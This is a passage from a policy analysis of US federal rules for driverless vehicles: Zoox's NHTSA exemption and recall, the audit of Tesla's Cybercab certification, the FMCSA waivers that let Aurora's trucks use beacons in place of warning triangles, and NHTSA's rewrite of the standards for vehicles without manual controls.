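| Operating area | Approved roads | Zoox must publish maps |
| When the exemption ends | Export or destroy the vehicles, or keep them off public roads | Vehicles may stay in service, under the terms, for life |

The slower reporting of lane departures looks like a mistake. If monthly reports are still due by the 15th of the next month, NHTSA may not learn of a lane departure on the first of a month until about six weeks later. Lane departures are a known weakness of Zoox's system, and the company has already recalled software that made its vehicles cross lane lines unnecessarily at intersections. Crashes still have short reporting deadlines, and Zoox must supply video and police reports. But lane departures are worth reporting because they can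 reveal a problem before anyone crashes.

The age limit also appears looser. Families with small children could ride, so the placement of the air-bag warning matters more than it did when nobody under 8 could board.

The rule on where remote assistants work does not cover how many vehicles each one watches, and an assistant in Nevada responsible for 40 cars may be less helpful than one abroad responsible for five.

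NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorization as it sees fit. Baker Donelson also describes a "kill switch" requirement, under which all the vehicles can be ordered to stop operating if an imminent safety risk appears. Nuro also had to be able to halt its whole fleet. The 2025 letter required a remote assistant who could stop a vehicle, which is adequate when the problem is confined to one vehicle. But a software fault can affect every vehicle at once, and assistants could not quickly stop a fleet of thousands one by one.

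Such an order is much easier to carry out with a company-owned fleet than with privately owned cars. Zoox pointed out in its 2025 request that it keeps the vehicles under its direct control and can deal with a problem quickly across all of them. A manufacturer of private cars has to persuade owners to stop driving, and some never reply. The ban on selling the robotaxis therefore improves safety somewhat.

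A fleet-wide stop can itself cause harm. Cars that stop in their lanes will block ambulances, as San Francisco complained Cruise's vehicles did, so the order has to let them drive to a curb or a depot. The order also has to get through to the cars. The 2025 letter counted any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and a vehicle that is offline when the order goes out will keep driving unless its software makes it stop when it loses its connection.

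### Eleven months instead of years

NHTSA announced a new approach to general exemptions in a letter of June 13, 2025. NHTSA (2025) admitted that its process was designed for traditional vehicles and had been slow with automated ones. It promised fuller instructions for applicants and exemption terms that it could update, and it expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years".

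Zoox's application, the first one for a passenger vehicle to reach a decision under the new approach, took 342 days. That is a few months faster than Nuro's, and GM never got an answer at all. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2025) appeared in September, a month after the application, but the agency did not ask for comments until the following March. The time divides up as follows:

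| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Application to the start of public comment | 201 |
| Comment period | 30 |
| End of comment period to announcement | 111 |

The public comment period was by far the shortest stage. Most of the time went on the first stage, when NHTSA was asking Zoox for more information, and Zoox was still filing answers and appendices in January 2026. This supports NHTSA's view that better applications would save the most time. The interim guidance is meant to improve them by listing what officials are likely to ask for. Sidley noted that the long list shows how much work an application takes. That work would be harder for a small company than for Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon. NHTSA may still ask questions after an applicant has supplied everything.

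The other change is a rule that NHTSA published on July 31, the same day as Zoox's grant. Part 555 had covered only vehicles built on or after the day an exemption took effect. The new rule lets NHTSA include vehicles built earlier. NHTSA issued it as an interim final rule, putting it into force before taking comments. At the request of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, NHTSA extended the comment deadline from August 31 to September 30.

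Zoox's demonstration exemption was due to expire on August 4, after which its fleet would have had to leave public roads. Under the old wording, the new exemption would have covered only robotaxis that Zoox had yet to build. The existing fleet would have needed another demonstration exemption and could not have charged fares. The change allowed Zoox to use its 105 vehicles for the paid service.

There is a reasonable argument for the rule beyond Zoox's convenience. A vehicle built before an exemption is granted is no more dangerous than an identical one built afterward, and destroying it would protect nobody. Manufacturers can also begin production while they wait for a decision. The drawback is that a company can now build many vehicles before asking for permission, which makes a refusal much more expensive and so perhaps less likely. Zoox had certified its vehicles without NHTSA's agreement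 and still received an exemption covering them, which may encourage other companies to do the same.

### Fares and state permission

The exemption allows Zoox to charge for rides in the vehicle under federal law. States decide who may run a taxi service, so Zoox still needs their approval, and in some places local approval too, before it can collect fares.

California requires two agencies to approve paid rides in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and for deployment, and a company with only a testing permit may not charge passengers. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride services, must then authorize the paid rides. When NHTSA announced the exemption, Zoox was carrying people in San Francisco and Las Vegas as part of testing, so in California it still needed a deployment permit and the commission's authorization. Nevada also licenses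 companies that carry paying passengers in driverless cars, but the process there was shorter, and *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) described the grant as clearing the way for commercial service in Las Vegas.

State permits can matter more than federal standards once the cars are running. Cruise's Bolts met every federal standard, but California took them off the road after a crash in 2023. States can also consider how well the cars drive, which NHTSA says it can't do when it decides on an exemption. But state officials have no agreed test for driving either, so they tend to judge by incidents.

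In September 2026, Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Zoox had added Houston and San Diego to its testing program.

### The smoke recall

The incident behind Zoox's recall of all 105 vehicles occurred on June 20, about six weeks before the grant. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed out, after which first responders put cones across two of the three lanes.

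Zoox told NHTSA about the event on June 25, as the demonstration exemption required. The Standing General Order would not have required a report because there was no crash. Without the exemption's reporting rules, NHTSA might well have heard about the event later, or only from the fire department. Zoox's safety committee found no similar events and no injuries, and decided on July 7 to issue a recall. Zoox later sent a software update to every affected vehicle.

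On July 8, the day after Zoox's recall decision, Morrison published an open letter to developers about what he called a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. He warned that failing to detect an emergency scene and respond properly was a "functional insufficiency", which is close to saying that NHTSA could treat it as a defect. Three weeks later, the agency approved Zoox's application, even though Zoox had just recalled its fleet to fix the same sort of failure. The approval is consistent with the agency's view of the law, under which it addresses a vehicle's behavior at a fire scene through recalls and conditions, and doesn't consider it when comparing mirrors and brakes.

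### Beyond 5,000 vehicles

Funk and O'Neil reported that Amazon hopes to eventually build up to 10,000 robotaxis a year at a plant near Silicon Valley. That is four times what the exemption allows, so Zoox's plans depend on NHTSA rewriting the standards. According to Sidley, the agency plans to revise all eight waived standards, seven of them through rules aimed specifically at automated vehicles. NHTSA has written that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes the revisions.

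The conditions would then no longer apply to new vehicles. For as long as a robotaxi built under the exemption runs, Zoox must have a remote assistant available for it, report its lane departures and remain subject to a fleet-wide stop order. An identical robotaxi built after the standards change could come with only Zoox's own certificate, and NHTSA would know much less about how it drives, unless the agency has written a standard for the software by then. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

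## Tesla's Cybercab: certification without an exemption

The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began selling rides in it in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, before NHTSA had exempted the car or changed the standards. Tesla had certified that the car meets every applicable federal standard, as Zoox had done with its own robotaxi in 2022. NHTSA opened an audit (AQ26002) of Tesla's certification the day the service began. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), though Tesla started the service with only a small number of them.

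Tesla differs from Zoox mainly in scale. WardsAuto reported that Tesla had not applied for a general exemption and that its Austin plant can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, which is more than 50 times the number an exemption allows.

Tesla also wants to sell the car, which Zoox is not allowed to do with its robotaxi. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told analysts in October that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, starting small. Musk said Tesla would keep most of them for its own ride service, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

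### What NHTSA asked

On September 10 NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, the same kind of compulsory questionnaire it had sent Zoox. A Tesla officer must swear that the answers are complete and accurate. Incomplete or false answers can bring penalties of up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

The order contained 21 requests. According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), Tesla had to list every requirement it judged inapplicable, explain why, and hand over any evidence that the cars fail a standard, even from tests it considered invalid. Request 19 quotes the brake standard's rule that a foot control must activate the service brakes. NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with that rule without such a control.

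Three of the requests concern temporary controls. Teslarati reported in April that earlier test Cybercabs had temporary steering wheels and pedals, while the production cars then leaving the factory had none. NHTSA asked whether Tesla relied on such equipment to certify the car and, if so, how removing it complies with the federal ban on making required safety equipment inoperative.

If Tesla's certificate depends on a temporary pedal, the car that carries passengers lacks a part that made it compliant. If it doesn't, Tesla still has to explain how a car without a pedal meets a rule that requires one. A test with a temporary pedal could show that the brakes stop the car within 70 meters, but not that the finished car has a foot control.

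Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA moved the deadline from September 30 to October 30. Tesla answered, but according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Zoox's reply to its own order in 2022 is at least partly public, so outsiders could see the company's reasoning. NHTSA appears to have announced no finding on the Cybercab by early December 2026.

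### Google's question in 2015

Many standards mention a driver. When software does all the driving, one could conclude that there is no driver and those standards no longer apply, or that the software is the driver and they still apply to it.

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how to interpret "driver" for a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google worried that passengers with access to controls might override the software's good decisions. It suggested that NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless in such a car, treat the software as the driver, or treat the person in the left front seat as the driver.

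NHTSA (2016) replied to Google that the software was the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is whatever does the driving. It did not accept Google's suggestion that rules mentioning a driver were inapplicable. Tesla's current position is probably close to Google's.

The choice between these readings can affect safety. Standard No. 124 requires the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator, and a car that kept accelerating would be just as dangerous without a human driver. If a car with no accelerator pedal is considered to have no driver, the rule does not apply. If the software is considered the driver, the engine must still return to idle when the software stops requesting power. NHTSA treated the software as the driver under No. 124, but conceded that it would have to work out how to check compliance.

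NHTSA's reading can also weaken a safety protection, as with the seat-belt warning. Standard No. 208 required a warning for the driver's seat, but that warning serves no purpose when the driver is software. NHTSA recommended that Google sound a warning whenever any occupied seat had an unfastened belt, but it could not make this a requirement by interpretation.

### Where the wording stopped NHTSA

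Treating software as the driver did not make Google's car compliant. The agency went through the standards one provision at a time, with different results:

| Standard | Wording | NHTSA's answer in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 207, seats | "Each vehicle shall have an occupant seat for the driver" | Software needs no seat |
| No. 114, rollaway | The car may leave park only after "the service brake" is "depressed" | Software may apply the brake, but NHTSA needed more information |
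| No. 101, controls | Controls must be "operable by" the driver | Software may operate them, but NHTSA had no test |
| No. 111, mirrors | A mirror "shall provide the driver a view" of the road behind | The view may go to software, but NHTSA had no test |
| No. 108, turn signals | The signal must be "capable of cancellation by a manually operated control" | Software does not satisfy the wording |
| No. 108, headlamps | The beam switch must work by a movement of "the driver's hand or foot" | Software does not satisfy the wording |
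| No. 135, brakes | Brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control" | Software does not satisfy the wording |

For controls and mirrors, the main obstacle was that NHTSA could not test the car. The agency's 2020 clarification about vehicles it can't test made that objection much weaker, so Tesla can certify on its own evidence on points where NHTSA told Google to wait.

The clarification doesn't resolve the last three rows, because their text refers to hands or feet, which software doesn't have. NHTSA wrote that an interpretation can explain a rule but can't change its clear language, even when the agency thinks the change would be good policy. It would have to amend the standard to remove the references to hands and feet, and it advised Google to apply for an exemption in the meantime.

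Some requirements cause no difficulty because they are conditional. No. 101 governs vehicles "fitted with" certain controls, so it regulates where a control goes but does not require one. No. 135 lets manufacturers either have the car warn the driver about worn brake linings or let someone check the linings from outside, and NHTSA expected that Google could use the outside check. NHTSA also pointed out that No. 108 has a separate provision for a "semi-automatic" headlamp switch, which Google had not asked about. That provision may offer Tesla a way around the headlamp wording.

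The missing steering wheel therefore seems the easiest of the Cybercab's omissions to defend, and the missing brake pedal the hardest. NHTSA agreed in 2016 that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel, though several tests assumed one. The missing mirrors are harder to defend than the missing wheel. NHTSA thought the mirror rule might be unnecessary for Google's car but said Google had not shown this, and NHTSA inspectors later listed the missing mirrors on Zoox's robotaxi as an apparent violation.

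NHTSA limited its 2016 answers to Google's design and reserved the right to change them, so they do not decide Tesla's case. But NHTSA quoted to Tesla the same brake rule wording that Google's design could not satisfy.

### Whether the certificate can stand

Tesla has not published its legal argument. DaSilva (2026) reported in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that, in the company's view, federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the car. A reasonable case for this view would argue from purpose, as Zoox did, that a pedal nobody is supposed to press meets no safety need.

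NHTSA has sometimes reasoned in the same way. When it changed its crash-protection standards in 2022, it called manual controls "logically unnecessary" in vehicles driven only by software, according to Teslarati. The most helpful precedent for Tesla may be the seat rule, which required every vehicle to have a driver's seat. NHTSA decided that a car without a human driver didn't need one. Tesla can argue that if a rule beginning "Each vehicle shall have" doesn't have to apply to such a car, neither does the rule on brake pedals.

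The counterargument is that NHTSA could interpret the seat rule because it depends on the word "driver". The foot-control rule does not contain that word, so deciding who the driver is doesn't change what it requires. The 2022 precedent is also weaker than it looks, because NHTSA changed the text of the standards then and did not change the brake rule. In 2026 it proposed to drop the foot-control requirement for vehicles that people never drive, which suggests that the requirement had applied to them, though agencies also amend rules to remove doubt.

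Tesla's reading would also make the general exemption largely unnecessary. If rules written for drivers did not apply to driverless vehicles, a company could avoid the exemption's limit and conditions by leaving out the driver, and the vehicles that depart furthest from the standards would need the least permission.

Tesla therefore has the clearly weaker case on the brake pedal. It also has to be right about every standard, since NHTSA needs to find only one violation.

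Good faith may not help Tesla much either. The law excuses a company that used reasonable care and had no reason to know that its vehicles did not comply, but NHTSA had published its reading of the brake rule ten years earlier. Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, stressed that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). Moravy has said that Tesla was "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans for years. That might soften a penalty, but it does not show that NHTSA agreed to the plans.

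### If NHTSA rejects the certificate

NHTSA could decide that the Cybercab does not comply and order a recall. Recalls over a failed standard are common. In October 2025 Tesla recalled Cybertruck pickups because their parking lights could exceed the limit in the lighting standard (NHTSA, *Front Parking Lights May Be Too Bright/FMVSS 108*, 2025). Software can dim a light, but if the Cybercab needed a pedal, Tesla would have to install one, take its cars off the road, or buy back any it had already sold. Buybacks would become more expensive with every sale, which gives NHTSA a reason to decide before deliveries begin.

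Tesla could respond by asking NHTSA to excuse it from the recall, which the law allows when a violation is inconsequential to safety. A missing pedal in a car that nobody drives seems like a good candidate for this relief. But the relief covers only vehicles already built, so it would not let Tesla go on building more.

NHTSA could also seek a fine for breaking the ban on noncompliant vehicles, again capped at $139 million. If Tesla built 125,000 cars in a year, the maximum would be about $1,100 for each car, which Musk has promised to sell for under $30,000. A fine of that size would not stop a determined company, but the government can also ask for a court order to stop further sales.

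Tesla could also reach a settlement like Zoox's. A special exemption on the terms Zoox received in 2025 would end paid rides, at least for a while. A general exemption would allow fares but limit production to 2,500 cars a year. Under a rule change NHTSA made in July 2026, it could also cover Cybercabs that Tesla has already built.

Finally, NHTSA could keep the audit open until it has changed the standards. Its audit of Zoox lasted 29 months. When it announced the Cybercab audit, the agency said that it hoped to finish eight rule changes "in the coming months" and that existing standards remain in force until then. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the standards will survive or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters.

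A manufacturer certifies a car to the standards in force on the day it builds the car, so a Cybercab built in 2026 would still violate the old brake rule after new rules took effect. In practice, NHTSA would have little reason to force Tesla to add a pedal that newer cars could leave out.

### What this does to companies that asked first

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certificate, Zoox will have agreed to a production limit and a long list of conditions unnecessarily. It could certify its next robotaxis as compliant and build as many as it liked. Companies with similar vehicles would have little reason to apply for exemptions, so NHTSA would lose the reports that come with them. Waymo, which cited federal law as the reason its cars kept human controls, would also have paid for equipment it could have left out.

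A quick rejection of Tesla's certification would reward the companies that followed the exemption procedure. Zoox would keep its permission to charge fares while Tesla applied for the same permission, and Tesla's factory would be of little use until NHTSA changed the standards.

The audit seems most likely to outlast the old rules, given how long the Zoox audit took and how much NHTSA wants the new ones. Tesla would have built Cybercabs without a production limit in the meantime. Other companies would learn that applying for an exemption can put them at a disadvantage. GM and Ford asked for exemptions first and never received an answer, while Tesla may benefit from a new rule without ever having accepted a condition.

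NHTSA could narrow this gap without deciding the legal question. It can demand information from a company that has no exemption, so it could order Tesla to report mileage, lane departures and stalled vehicles, as it required Zoox to do in 2025. That would remove much of the advantage of avoiding an exemption, though Tesla would still face no limit on the number of vehicles.

### The duties that remain

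A self-certified vehicle still has to comply with a good deal of federal law. The table compares the Cybercab with Zoox's robotaxi under the 2026 exemption.

| Subject | Cybercab, self-certified | Zoox, exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Other standards, including crash protection | Must meet them all | Must meet all but the waived parts |
| Safety defects, including in software | Must recall | Must recall |
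| Crashes | Standing General Order | Standing General Order and the exemption's own terms |
| State and local permission | Needed where the law requires it | Needed where the law requires it |
| Number of vehicles | No limit | 2,500 a year |
| Public comment before deployment | None | 30 days |
| Lane departures and traffic citations | No routine report | Monthly report |
| Remote assistants and fleet-wide stop | No federal requirement | Required |
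| Sale to the public | Allowed if the car complies | Forbidden |
| Label | States that the car meets the standards | Lists the standards the car does not meet |

NHTSA can also use its defect power to address how the car drives, whatever the outcome of the audit. In July 2026 it stepped up an investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which people must supervise. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concerns whether the software detects when poor visibility has degraded its performance and alerts the driver in time. A Cybercab has no driver to alert and relies on cameras alone, while several competitors add radar and lidar, so a failure to notice fog or glare could be more serious in this car.

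The duty to report crashes matters more for the Cybercab than for Zoox's vehicle because crash reports are the federal government's main routine source of information about how the Cybercab drives. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, noted that NHTSA was already investigating why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

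Even perfect crash reporting would leave out events without a collision. If a Cybercab drove into the smoke at a fire scene, as Zoox's robotaxi did in June 2026, and hit nothing, Tesla would have no routine duty to report it to NHTSA.

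## Driverless trucks and the warning-triangle rule

Tesla's dispute with NHTSA is about parts missing from a car. But the owner of a driverless truck can break the law even if the truck has every part the federal standards require, including a steering wheel and pedals. When the truck stops at the roadside, the law requires a person to get out and place warning triangles.

The rule belongs to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the Department of Transportation agency that regulates how trucking companies and their drivers operate vehicles. NHTSA, which is part of the same department, regulates how companies build them. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), a driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for any reason other than traffic must turn on the hazard flashers. Within ten minutes, the driver must also place warning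 devices at set positions behind and in front of the truck, which can mean walking 100 feet along the road. The devices are normally three reflective triangles, but burning flares are also allowed. Placement rules differ within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill, where approaching drivers might not see the truck in time.

A truck with nobody aboard can't obey this rule. Treating the software as the driver, as NHTSA did for Google in 2016, doesn't help, because software can't put out triangles. A company could send crews to place them, but a crew driving at 60 mph covers ten miles in the required ten minutes, so the company would need a crew on duty about every 20 miles along each route. A depot worker can take over some of a driver's other duties, such as inspecting the truck before a trip, but can't cover this one because the truck may break down far from the depot.

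### Lights on the cab

FMCSA (2023) announced in March that Waymo and Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, had applied for a five-year exemption. It would cover trucks with a Level 4 system, which does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, without a person ready to take over. Instead of putting out triangles, these trucks would flash amber beacons mounted high on the cab, facing forward and backward. The companies needed relief from the rules on where warning devices must be placed and which devices are permitted, and from a rule that exterior lamps must burn steadily.

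Beacons have one clear advantage in that the truck can switch them on as soon as it stops. Triangles can take ten minutes to put out, and they can fall over or blow away.

The weakness of beacons is that they are at the front of the truck, ahead of a long trailer, while triangles stand behind it. If the cab is 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear and a triangle stands 100 feet behind the trailer, the beacon is 160 feet farther from an approaching car. At 70 mph, a driver who could see both devices from the same distance would notice the beacon about a second and a half later. The beacon therefore has to be visible from farther away to give the same warning.

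### What the two studies found

The companies submitted two studies from 2022, both of which FMCSA summarized in its 2024 decision.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared beacons with warning triangles in a study for Waymo on a closed test track. The 48 participants, half by day and half at night, drove past a truck stopped on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder after a curve. The study concluded that participants preferred the beacons, but eight of the ten who answered which device better signaled a stopped truck chose triangles. At the curve in daylight, all 12 drivers who encountered triangles noticed the truck, compared with 9 of the 12 who encountered beacons.

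FMCSA called the beacons' performance at the curve significantly worse, which overstates what 24 drivers can show. Suppose the devices were equally noticeable and three of the drivers were going to miss the truck anyway. The chance that all three would happen to be in the beacon group is

(12 × 11 × 10) / (24 × 23 × 22) ≈ 0.11

so the result could easily be luck. It is still a poor basis for claiming that the two devices are equally good.

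Aurora's study was more realistic. It parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. The drivers didn't know about the study. Aurora tested beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes at each of four places (a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and just past a hill crest), both by day and at night. Overall, the response rate was 2.75 percent higher for beacons than for triangles.

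However, triangles did better in five of the eight comparisons. On the straight road they did slightly better both by day and at night. At each of the other three places, the device that did better by day did worse at night, which looks more like chance than an effect of the lights. The large number of vehicles doesn't rule out chance, because all those that passed in the same eight minutes met the same traffic and weather.

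Neither study tested a stopped truck with no beacons or triangles. Drivers may move over only because they see a truck with its hazard lights flashing, in which case they would respond the same way to both devices even if neither had any effect.

### The refusal

FMCSA received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the exemption, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Supporters included the National Fraternal Order of Police and the American Trucking Associations. Those raising concerns included several unions and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who run their own trucks.

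FMCSA refused the application on December 27, 2024. It objected most to the breadth of the request, which covered the applicants, "similarly situated companies" and any arrangement of lights "of similar effectiveness". The agency could not judge or monitor unspecified devices.

It also found gaps in the evidence. The studies didn't report the weather or how sharp the curves were, and they didn't test different trailer heights. People appeared to have switched on the beacons in both studies, so neither showed that the driving software would do so in time. The companies said that beacons should have backup power but gave no evidence of how they would provide it. Commenters also asked how the lights would work if the truck was lying on its side.

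FMCSA didn't reject the idea of beacons. It said that an application for better-defined beacons, specified companies and particular locations remained possible.

### A lawsuit and a year of waivers

Aurora sued in January 2025. It called the refusal "arbitrary" and "capricious", according to SlashGear's *This Obscure Law Could Slow Autonomous Trucking To A Crawl*. Lawyers use these terms for an agency decision made without adequate reasons. In October FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver, and *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025), in the trade magazine CCJ, reported that Aurora would file to dismiss the suit.

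A waiver differs from an exemption mainly in length, with a limit of three months, and the law reserves it for "nonemergency and unique events". FMCSA must publish a request for an exemption and take comments, but it can grant a waiver without doing either. The first waiver began on October 10, 2025. Under FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), the agency would reissue the waiver each time it expired unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem appeared, and it did so three times.

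FMCSA (2026) told Aurora in an April letter that the event was unique because nobody had operated a commercial truck before without a driver who could put out warning triangles. This reasoning is strained. Stopping at the roadside is routine for a trucking company, and a three-month limit has little effect if the agency promises renewal from the start.

The waiver's terms were much narrower than the original request:

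- Trucks had to operate primarily on Interstate highways, without passengers, hazardous materials, tanks, or double or triple trailers.
- The beacons had to meet set requirements for brightness, position, timing and backup power.
- Companies had to report crashes, beacon use and malfunctions.

Other companies could use the waiver too. FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) required a company to certify by email that it had the beacons and would follow the terms. The company could start once FMCSA acknowledged the email or one business day had passed. Kodiak Robotics, another developer of self-driving trucks, signed up. FMCSA knew who was using the beacons without having to approve each company's system first.

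### The five-year exemption

Aurora also applied for a new exemption, and FMCSA requested comments on it in April 2026. The agency granted it in October, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*. The exemption runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031, and again covers other companies that notify FMCSA and meet the conditions.

*U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) describes the terms of the approval. The beacons must come on as soon as possible, and no later than five minutes after the truck stops. Each truck must stay within the operational design domain validated for it. Companies must report annually, and within five days of certain crashes.

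The five-minute limit is half the time a driver gets to put out triangles, but it is generous for a light that software can switch on at once. In Aurora's study, about 55 vehicles passed every minute, so around 270 could pass an unlit truck in five minutes.

Aurora supported its application with its record under the first waiver. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in three months and used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total, with no malfunctions and no crashes while stopped with the beacons on. That is useful evidence that the beacons work reliably, but it says almost nothing about whether they prevent crashes. At the traffic rate in Aurora's study, about 33,000 vehicles would pass in ten hours. If none of them hits the truck, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below

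3 / 33,000 ≈ 1 in 11,000

for each passing vehicle. At that risk, cars would hit a truck stopped on the same highway about once every three hours, which would be an appalling record.

OOIDA objected that the evidence didn't cover enough weather, lighting, traffic and road conditions. The owner of three dump trucks pointed out, in a comment that CDLLife published, that triangles need no power and stay visible after a total electrical failure. Backup power protects against one failed circuit, but a serious crash or fire could disable both the main and backup supplies.

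### Whether the evidence or the policy had changed

Aurora's evidence on how motorists react was the same two studies that FMCSA had found inadequate in 2024. The April letter addresses many of the earlier objections in different ways.

| FMCSA's objection in 2024 | Its answer in April 2026 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any company could use the beacons | Others must notify FMCSA and certify that they comply | The request |
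| The beacons were poorly defined | The waiver fixes their position and brightness | The request |
| A power failure could disable them | The waiver requires backup power | The conditions |
| FMCSA could not monitor the results | Companies must file reports | The conditions |
| A curve or hill could hide them | Trucks stay mainly on Interstates, which have few sharp curves | The conditions |
| Triangles did better in five of eight comparisons | The differences on straight roads were immaterial | FMCSA's reading of the results |
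| No study tested a truck without beacons or triangles | Nobody knows how much triangles help, so a similar response is enough | FMCSA's reasoning |

The narrower request and the new conditions are good reasons for a different decision, and FMCSA had invited an application of this kind. But the limit to Interstates is only a partial answer, because Aurora did its tests on an Interstate, and FMCSA noted in 2024 that the track curve where three drivers missed the truck didn't look very sharp on the map in Waymo's study.

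Twelve days after the refusal, FMCSA wrote in a research notice that nobody had settled whether warning devices improve safety at all. The agency had held the missing comparison against the applicants in 2024, but in 2026 it treated the lack of knowledge about triangles as a point in their favor. The later position is fairer to Aurora, which could hardly prove that its lights matched a benefit nobody had measured. But it also let FMCSA approve the beacons without knowing whether they work as warnings.

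Policy had also changed. FMCSA refused the request in the last weeks of the Biden administration and granted the waivers under an administration that wanted automated vehicles on the road. It cited innovation and commercial deployment as reasons the waiver was in the public interest. A narrower request might have succeeded in 2024, but the agency would probably have wanted better studies before allowing thousands of trucks to use beacons, as Aurora projects over the next five years.

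### How FMCSA's test differs from NHTSA's

Both agencies require equivalent safety, but they compare different things.

| | FMCSA exemption | NHTSA general exemption, on the equivalent-safety ground |
|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Operating a truck in a way the rules forbid | Building and selling a vehicle that does not meet the standards |
| Safety test | Safety is likely to be at least as good as without the exemption | The vehicle is at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles |
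| Public interest | No separate finding, though a waiver needs one | Required |
| Limit on numbers | None | 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Longest term | 5 years, renewable | 2 years, renewable |

NHTSA could approve Nuro's vehicle by comparing it with an identical one that had mirrors and a windshield. FMCSA can't make that comparison, because a driverless truck that obeyed the triangle rule would need a person. It has to consider what would happen without the exemption. Beacons spare people from walking beside fast traffic if companies would otherwise keep drivers in their trucks or send out crews, but not if companies would otherwise leave the trucks off the road. In 2024 FMCSA gave this benefit no weight, partly because the applicants said that no human drivers would be affected. In 2026, according to Cruz, it emphasized the benefit.

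The triangle rule protects motorists coming up behind a stopped truck, and they are still at risk when the truck has no driver. By contrast, NHTSA could waive the mirror requirement for Nuro's vehicle without testing how anyone would react, because the mirrors served a driver and the vehicle had none. A laboratory can measure how bright a beacon is, but not whether a tired driver at night will understand it and move over. Finding that out requires tests on drivers, with triangles, with beacons and with neither, on sharp curves and in bad weather. FMCSA would also have to repeat the tests as beacons spread, because drivers may respond differently to an unfamiliar light than to one they see every day.

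Aurora could collect much of this evidence in normal service. In 2022 it used sensors on a parked truck to record when passing cars moved over. But the reports described in FMCSA's April letter cover crashes and the beacons' performance, not how other drivers react. With little extra effort, the agency could have answered the question it left open by requiring data on those reactions.

### Rules still to come

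FMCSA was already working on a rule for companies that operate automated trucks when it refused the first application. The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy also includes plans to regulate driverless trucks, according to Lockridge's *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026). As of early December, Congress appears not to have passed the House transportation bill that would write such rules into law.

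Aurora also suggested that FMCSA consider letting ordinary trucks use the beacons. The safety argument is strongest for those trucks, because their drivers would no longer have to walk along a highway at night to place triangles. The October exemption doesn't cover ordinary trucks.

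## Rewriting the standards for vehicles without controls

An exemption leaves the old rule in force for everyone else. Regulators can instead rewrite the rule around its purpose and remove the part that assumes a human driver, so that any company can comply without an exemption. NHTSA did this in 2022 for standards that protect people in a crash. In 2026 it proposed similar changes to six more standards, most of which help a driver avoid a crash.

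### The 2022 rule on protecting occupants

The crash protection standards were the easier half to rewrite because a collision can injure the person in the left front seat with or without a steering wheel. NHTSA mostly had to change how the standards describe that seat. It published a preliminary notice in 2019, a proposal in 2020 and the final rule on March 30, 2022. The rule amended 13 standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

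The rule adapts the standards largely through definitions. It defines a driver's seat as one with immediate access to manual driving controls, so a car without such controls has no driver's seat. Its left front seat becomes a passenger seat and must protect its occupant as the right front seat does. The rule also exempts vehicles built to carry no people from requirements that protect occupants, so a delivery van without seats doesn't need air bags.

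The rule made part of GM's second petition unnecessary, but it did not change the standards for brakes, lights, mirrors and wipers. Those standards treat the driver as someone who uses the equipment by sight, hand and foot, not only as an occupant to protect, so NHTSA had to decide what would take the driver's place.

### Six standards proposed, five announced

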